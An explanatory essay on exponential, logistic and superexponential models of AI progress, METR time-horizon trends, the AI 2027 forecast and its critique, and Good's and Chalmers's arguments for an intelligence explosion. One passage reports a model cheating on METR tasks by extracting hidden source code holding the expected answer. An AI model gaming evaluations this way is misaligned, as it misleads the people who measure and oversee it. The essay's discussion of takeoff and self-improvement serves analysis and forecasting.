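# Exponential and evolutionary models of AI progress, and why arguments for a fast takeoff reject them

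## Growth curves, feedback loops and what the dispute is about

In an exponential model of AI progress, the ability of AI systems grows by the same percentage in each equal period. An evolutionary model treats AI as developing the way species do, through small variations and slow selection. Forecasters have used both as starting points. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to months, or at most a few years. Most people who argue for one start instead from a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They claim that once this loop runs, the process behind past growth has changed, so the earlier growth curve is no longer a safe guide.

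### Kinds of growth

Words such as "exponential" describe how a number changes over time. For AI, that number is a measure of capability, such as a benchmark score, computing efficiency or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Three short sequences are enough to distinguish the main kinds of growth.

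| Growth | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | add 1 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | multiply by 2 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5 |

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time stays constant. The equation for exponential growth is dA/dt = kA, which means that the rate at which a quantity A changes is a fixed multiple k of its present size. In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so the doubling time shrinks.

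The bottom row of the table climbs steeply but stays finite at every step. Singular growth is the special case of superexponential growth in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Its best-known form is hyperbolic growth, where the quantity is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. For example, if the quantity is 100 divided by the number of years remaining, it is 1 with a century to go, 2 after fifty years, 4 after another twenty-five, and 8 after another twelve and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the hundred years.

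Growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time, which would be a mathematical singularity, but the two are easy to confuse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI feedback loops, gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, growth would remain superexponential, but the measure would never reach infinity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, notes that "Singularity" has become a common label for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, even one whose curve has no mathematical singularity.

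Ord doubts that anyone in the field who uses a singular formula expects an actual infinity; they expect the formula to stop matching reality at some earlier point. Growth often then slows into an S-shaped curve. The standard one is the logistic, which subtracts a term from exponential growth: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. The subtracted term is negligible while A is small and cancels all growth as A approaches K. Biologists have fitted this curve to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

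In the early stage of growth, a logistic curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles at each step, so that it reaches 16 after four steps. A logistic curve with the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 15.8, a gap that measurement noise would hide. After ten steps, the exponential has reached 1,024 and the logistic only about 506.

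Whether progress is exponential also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength, and those odds have grown exponentially. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description is better. So "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the measure. Singular growth depends less on the measure, because if a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm.

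### Speed and shape

A short doubling time means that growth is fast, but growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time shrinks.

A perfectly steady exponential can be very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors to get there: about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, rounded down. Ten years at that pace, with no acceleration whatever, would multiply effective compute by ten billion. (How much capability this would buy is a separate matter. If each further gain needs exponentially more compute, capability grows only linearly.)

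Superexponential growth can also be slow for a very long time. If one quantity doubles every year and another, starting at the same size, grows by 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, 3% in the third and so on, the accelerating quantity takes about 220 years to catch up. "Superexponential" means only that the growth eventually overtakes an exponential, which may happen too late to matter in practice.

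Faster progress can make AI harder to manage safely even if the growth curve keeps its shape. Ord imagines that AI research by humans alone would follow some path, and that AI help lets the world move along the same path ten times as fast. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, and companies, regulators and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. Even if AI progress stays exponential, it may therefore not stay manageable, and anyone who shows that it will become superexponential still has to say when.

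### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement, in Ord's broad sense, is any contribution by AI systems to the research that produces more capable AI systems. The term applies whether humans do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. His early examples include AI that found better methods for training neural networks, AI that found faster ways to multiply matrices (the central arithmetic operation in those networks) and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems. By this definition recursive self-improvement has already begun, but we can infer very little about takeoff from that alone.

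In the feedback loop, AI speeds up research, which makes AI systems faster, more capable and cheaper to run in large numbers, and those systems speed up research again. I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, concluded from a similar loop that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Each turn of the loop takes time because people or AI systems have to design, train and test the next system. Ord calls this period the generation time and distinguishes it from the doubling time. A loop that doubles capability with each one-second turn has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it with each two-second turn, but the second loop's generation time is twice as long.

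It is an open question whether the feedback loop might multiply the speed of progress once, without changing the shape of the growth curve, or raise the growth rate with every cycle. Genewein and colleagues allow for superexponential and even hyperbolic growth, but they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually lowers growth rates long before any singularity. They add that nobody knows at what point such friction would set in for automated AI research.

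"Takeoff" refers to the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to a higher one. A fast takeoff does not strictly require a superexponential curve, since a steep enough exponential would also reach the higher level quickly. But the higher level has to be reachable, so a logistic curve with its ceiling just above human level would rule out a takeoff of any speed.

### Description, forecast and premise

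A growth curve can summarise past measurements, forecast future ones, or serve as a premise in an argument, such as the argument that AI progress is exponential and therefore no sudden jump will occur. These uses are easy to confuse. A good fit to the data is enough for a summary, but an argument of this kind needs a reason to believe that whatever produced the curve will keep working in the same way, even under conditions the data never covered.

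World population is the classic warning against extrapolating growth curves. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve fitted the data very well, with a typical deviation of about 7%, but it reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years from the figures of his own day, and Napoleon to within 30. To explain the growth, they proposed that people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population can master its environment better and may grow faster per head, whereas crowded animals would grow more slowly.

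According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the forecast was closer to the truth in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, but actual growth began to fall behind it around 1993. Birth rates had dropped, and the global rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. The formula gives roughly 50 billion people for 2023. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the present population at around 8.3 billion.

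The three scientists may not have believed their own date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected social or biological limits to intervene. The text of von Foerster's paper gives this reading some support. Its subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as before, and its last pages discuss how humanity might keep its population steady by having fewer children.

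Exponential extrapolations of population have failed as well as hyperbolic ones. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) examines the record from 10,000 BCE to 2023. For the first seven thousand years, the population grew along a slow exponential, taking about three thousand years to triple. Had that continued, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today, a fortieth of the actual number. Growth instead became superexponential, then sped up again around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. After 2000 the data stopped following the hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in about 2030. Each curve fitted its own period well, but extrapolating it failed because the underlying process changed.

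In AI too, a curve can fit past data well without giving a reliable forecast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's turning point fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, so this one would never rise above twice its height on that date, a prediction that later models can easily test. Ge and colleagues argue that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve. They call continued exponential growth plausible and did not offer their logistic curve as a serious forecast.

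The dispute over takeoff is mostly about the third use. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept that an exponential describes the past decade of AI progress quite well, but object that human researchers produced that progress, so a curve drawn from it is weak evidence about a time when AI systems do the research. Anyone who replaces the exponential with a hyperbola also needs to explain why the new process would keep to that shape.

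### Three schools of thought about the singularity

Much confusion about who assumes what comes from the word "singularity", which covers several separate ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

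The core claim of Accelerating Change, a view associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so people who judge by the change they have seen in their own lifetimes will underestimate future change. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which make it possible to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045, according to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum.

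Event Horizon is the school of Vernor Vinge, who Yudkowsky says coined the term. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by smarter minds will differ in kind from the present. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such a mind would do requires being as smart as it is, much as knowing the chess computer Deep Blue's next move requires playing at its level.

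Yudkowsky places himself, with Good, in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces minds far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky adds that the path need not be a smooth exponential.

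The core claims, that change accelerates, that smarter minds would make the future strange and that intelligence can be used to improve itself, support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 made by extending Moore's law, the long-running exponential in computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any forecast past that point contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. This forecast also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, on which progress would depart from the old curve once thinking ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Those two strong claims are also in tension with each other, but less so, since one can predict that a mind will become very powerful without being able to predict what it will do.

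Objections to Kurzweil's smooth curves therefore do not refute Good's feedback loop. A critic who shows that exponential trends usually break has refuted the strong claim of Accelerating Change, but the argument for an Intelligence Explosion does not depend on that claim.

None of the three schools starts from natural selection, the second candidate premise. People use it to argue for opposite conclusions. Some expect AI to improve gradually because species do, by trial and error over many generations. Others expect a jump because humans came to dominate the planet quickly after a comparatively small change in the brain.

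## The steady exponential: what it claims and how well it fits AI progress

The steady-exponential model needs only two numbers, a starting value A₀ and a doubling time T:

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here t is the time since the start, in the same units as T. If capability starts at 1 and T is six months, it reaches 4 after one year and 16 after two. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps up multiply capability by the same factor, the formula gives a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. Using the model to forecast assumes that T will stay the same in future years.

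### Moore's law and Kurzweil's law

Moore's law is the best-known case in which the doubling time stayed nearly constant for a long period. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. The trend lasted for decades, though growth was sometimes faster and sometimes slower than the long-run rate. Ord points out that sustaining it took ever more labour and capital.

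Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that chip speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially and that there is "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth", so he did not assume a constant doubling time. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) states briefly that the rate of progress itself rises exponentially in both biology and technology. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that this rate doubles every decade and that Moore's law is just one of the methods that have sustained exponential growth in computing.

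These statements contain two different claims. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, total progress follows an ordinary exponential, because the slope of an exponential is proportional to its height. This is enough to produce Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. If the 1990s count as ten years of progress, the next decade brings 20 years' worth, the one after it 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

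A rising growth rate is a much stronger claim than a constant one. If a quantity grew by 10% a year in one decade, 20% in the next and 40% in the one after, its doubling time would shrink. This is doubly exponential growth, which is superexponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil is therefore a superexponential theorist, although he still trusts smooth curves in a way that Yudkowsky disputes.

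### How METR measures time horizons

AI forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon more often than any other. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times.

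METR next fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. (This curve is not a model of logistic growth over time.) Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

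The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task may differ. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer to the project, who needs longer than someone familiar with it.

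METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times, depending on where the fit begins.

| Models released | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days, from the older task suite | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17-fold |

Part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. For this release, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

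The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Only 31 tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, since a model that solves almost everything in the suite could have a horizon of almost any length.

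Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

### A forecast from three doubling times

Any forecast depends heavily on which of the fitted rates it uses. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The table projects this figure forward at METR's fastest and slowest rates and at a doubling time of four months, counting 40 hours as a working week.

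| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | 206 hours (5 weeks) | 3,530 hours (88 weeks) |
| 4 months | 3 | 96 hours (2.4 weeks) | 768 hours (19 weeks) |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 39 hours (1 week) | 129 hours (3 weeks) |

After one year the fastest line is about five times as high as the slowest, and after two years it is 27 times as high. Two people can therefore agree that growth is exponential and start from the same measurement, yet disagree about whether AI will soon handle projects of three weeks or of nearly two years. An error in the starting value matters less over time than an error in the growth rate, because it changes every figure by the same factor. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 24 hours, every figure in the table doubles.

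METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

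OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Growth from 12 hours to about 40 in that time is 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. At one doubling every seven months, growth would not have reached a working week until February 2027, so that rate already looks too slow. This check is rough because the two figures come from different task suites and "about a working week" is imprecise.

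### One line, two lines or a rising curve

If the whole record followed a single exponential, METR's three doubling times should agree apart from noise. They differ by more than a factor of two, and the intervals for the fits since 2019 and since 2023 do not quite overlap. This is evidence against one steady rate, but it is weaker than it looks because the periods share many models and anyone who has seen the graph can choose a starting year that makes recent growth look fast.

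Two successive exponentials may fit better than one. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that growth was about 3-fold a year before 2024 and has been 10-fold a year since. It attributes the speedup to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing budgets. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share.

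A superexponential would also produce shorter doubling times in the later periods, so the January figures cannot distinguish it from a break, but later measurements can. If there was one break, the doubling time should have stayed about the same since 2024, whereas continued acceleration should have pushed it below 89 days. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is almost exactly 10-fold growth a year. Taken at face value, this favours a break followed by a steady exponential, with no sign yet of the expected slowdown. Because the task suite changed, however, the comparison is a weak test of small differences.

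METR itself fits a plain exponential. It compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowing and because small changes in the early data greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling. But the data in the comparison ended before most of the recent growth, and a superexponential curve milder than the hyperbola could have fitted better.

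The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a partial check using a broader set of tests. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The index also shows a faster pace from about 2024 and little change in the pace after that.

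A study that METR made inside Anthropic in late 2026, which included unreleased models, suggests that progress has sped up. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities, again measured by the Epoch index, had recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to AI research. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one can still argue that capabilities jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

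A trend with a break around 2024 fits the public record up to late 2026 better than a single exponential does, and data on the unreleased models suggest that growth may have sped up again since October 2025. A year of data from one company is too little to show whether that was a second break or the start of a continuous acceleration. Anthropic also had parts of the study redacted, so outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning.

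### The superexponential in AI 2027

Some forecasters built acceleration into their models before the data could show whether AI progress was accelerating. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence in 2027. A supporting forecast estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The forecasters put about 40% probability on exponential growth in METR's time horizon and about 40% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

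The most detailed criticism came later that year from a computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast used METR's horizon at 80% success, starting at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The next doublings take 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on. This is a geometric series, and infinitely many of its terms add up to a finite sum:

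4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

As a function of time t in months, the horizon is H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58. The exponent makes the horizon double in the first 4.5 months. The formula divides by zero at 45 months, so the growth is singular, although the forecasters described it only as superexponential.

The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would also reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. A Reddit user tested the full simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. A curve this insensitive to its starting point needs strong justification, although titotal accepts that a formula can be useful over a short range even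 if it breaks down later, and the forecast did switch to another method once the horizon was long enough.

The forecasters suggested, among other reasons, that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks may be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. Each step is roughly six doublings, and six successive 10% reductions shorten the doubling time by about half, which is consistent with their estimate. titotal doubts the premise for language models because they learn from examples, and far more examples exist of short tasks than of year-long ones.

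The forecasters also pointed to faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but a one-time boost from new training methods would produce the same pattern. Another argument was that the gap between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal showed that correcting for this would make recent growth slower, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.

None of these reasons involves AI speeding up AI research. The forecast added that effect separately to every curve, so even its "exponential" branch was superexponential. When titotal extended the speed-up formula back in time, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the actual benefit from AI tools at 3% to 30%.

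To show how little the data constrain such curves, titotal fitted two superexponentials, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. In one, each doubling took a fixed percentage less time than the last. The other, "quadexp", accelerated more gently. Both fit almost equally well, but by 2030 the first is at infinity and the second is at a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, without endorsing any of them. The table gives the dates at which they reach 1.5 months and ten years, the horizons that two of the forecasters had chosen as thresholds for a superhuman coder.

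| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle superexponential ("quadexp") | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

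By November 2026, the top two curves had proved wrong about their first predicted date. Leading models had a horizon of about a working week at 50% success and a shorter one at 80%. This counts against the steepest versions but does not refute the whole forecast, which spread its probability over many curves and dates.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and offered a $500 reward for them, but said the criticisms did not overturn their main conclusions. They defended publishing an imperfect model because it shows where the estimates come from and gives others something to criticise and improve. In his revised version, Lifland treated the 10% figure as uncertain and moved the median date for a superhuman coder to 2030 in his preferred model. He also raised the probability that growth eventually becomes superexponential to about 90%, which titotal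 found no better justified than before.

*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a forecasting curve must match past data, and that the critic, titotal, is too strict in several places. This has some merit, since a forecaster may expect conditions to change. But the forecaster must then justify the curve by explaining what will drive growth, and that explanation was the weakest part of the AI 2027 forecast. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, the researcher Hilton goes further and considers it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's data more than about 5% weight.

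### What the trend measures

In chess, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gained 40 points every year would improve its odds by about 26% a year. The two main measures of AI progress are related in much the same way. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the Epoch index rose by about 24 points while METR's time horizon doubled almost six times, or about once for every four points, so a steady linear rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

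Measuring capability in hours can make a single step look strangely large. The horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Claude Opus 4.6. If hours were the natural unit of capability, this step would have brought more progress than all earlier AI research combined.

Some measures can reach infinity through ordinary improvement. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate reliability. Suppose an AI system makes an average of four mistakes in every hundred hours of work, and that this falls to three, then two, one and none in successive years. The average time between mistakes rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and finally infinity. These values follow a hyperbola, even though the error rate has only fallen in a straight line to zero. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning an infinity that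 comes from the choice of measure.

METR's time horizon resembles a mean time between failures. An AI system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's suite at any length with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. This weakens one of titotal's objections to the AI 2027 curve, that an infinite time horizon makes no sense. It also weakens the argument for alarm, because a horizon that rose very fast would not by itself show that intelligence was growing without limit. Ord concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

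The horizon also varies enormously with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For its November update, METR gave models the more open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The length of the research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. These data cover only four months at one company, but they concern the work that matters most for a feedback loop in AI research.

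Models complete longer tasks than before partly because they get more thinking time. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* points out that developers let them use far more computing power on each attempt than they used to. Once the extra cost becomes too high, further doublings in task length will have to come from better models alone.

The same problem affects training. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord notes that the computing power behind past progress grew partly because companies spent more money and diverted existing chip production to AI. Neither can continue indefinitely, and new factories take time to build. He adds that even a perfect extrapolation of METR's trend would not give a date for human-level AI, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to it.

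## The argument for a fast takeoff, premise by premise

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff uses no measurements of AI progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would be a better designer than any person. Because people had designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. The same would be true of its successor, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

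The Decoder's reprint of Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* also quotes Good's forecast that people would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on when the machine is built.

A more serious gap in Good's argument is that it shows each machine is better than the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then rises forever but never gets 22% above its starting level. The argument needs a premise about the size of each improvement to show that machines will become far more intelligent than us.

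### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied that premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, set out the argument like this:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

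Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the next system or a deliberate effort to prevent it.

Chalmers gives two arguments that people will eventually build human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. This argument uses evolution as proof that human-level intelligence is possible, not as a guide to how fast AI will progress. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve. Even if it did, anyone considering the question would live on a planet where it had evolved.

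Chalmers bases the step beyond human level on the idea that most methods of building AI can be extended. Programmers can improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation is an exception, since copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. He also points out that new computing products soon make old ones obsolete. This argument draws on past progress, but it requires only that a better version will follow, at whatever rate.

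The step to superintelligence is Good's feedback loop. If the first AI to surpass its makers is δ times as intelligent as they are, and every AI can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then AIs will reach any level of intelligence after enough generations. Chalmers derives this from his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people, at level 1, can build an AI at level 1.1, then that AI can build one at 1.21. The thesis is not enough by itself, because people must first be able to build something more intelligent than themselves. If the best they could build were at 0.9, its successor would be at most 0.81.

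Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one kind of AI that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, and he does not claim that it holds for all systems or without limit. The thesis could also be about programming ability instead of general intelligence, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers and that other important abilities improve along with programming ability.

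The thesis is still easy to doubt. A teacher once offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument, in which a "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers, including at teaching teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. AI design may differ in both respects, but defenders of the thesis have to show that it does. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on the thesis.

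None of the three premises is about the past growth rate of AI. Chalmers distrusts forecasts from hardware trends because he thinks finding the right software is the greater obstacle.

One older argument does rely on an exponential trend. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in a 1996 essay. It assumes that designers need two years of their own working time to double computing speed. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete and stopped arguing from hardware trends.

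### What the premises yield

Chalmers allows decades for each "soon", though he considers years a reasonable estimate. His conclusion could therefore be true without a fast takeoff. To argue for a faster takeoff, he adds that AI beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so later steps should take less time than the first.

The table shows how much depends on timing. It starts at human level and defines superintelligence as a hundredfold gain, a threshold Chalmers offers as an example.

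| Gain per generation | Time per generation | Generations to 100-fold | Total time | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 49 | 49 years | exponential |
| 10% | 1 week | 49 | 49 weeks | exponential |
| 10%, then 11%, 12% and so on | 1 year | 24 | 24 years | superexponential |
| 10% | 1 year at first, with each generation working 1.1 times as fast as the last | 49 | 10.9 years | hyperbolic, infinite at 11 years |
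| 10%, then 5%, 2.5% and so on | 1 year | never | never | levels off at 1.21 times human level |

With equal percentage gains and a fixed generation time, the loop produces an ordinary exponential. Intelligence doubles about every 7.3 generations, which means every seven years or every seven weeks depending on how long a generation takes. The proportionality thesis leaves that length open. (If each generation added a fixed amount, say a tenth of human intelligence, growth would be only linear, and a hundredfold gain would take 990 generations.)

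Growth can be faster than exponential only if the percentage gains rise or the generations get shorter. Chalmers suspects that the gains would rise, because a 10% increase in ability could lead to many breakthroughs. But Ord shows that even rising gains can't produce a singularity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

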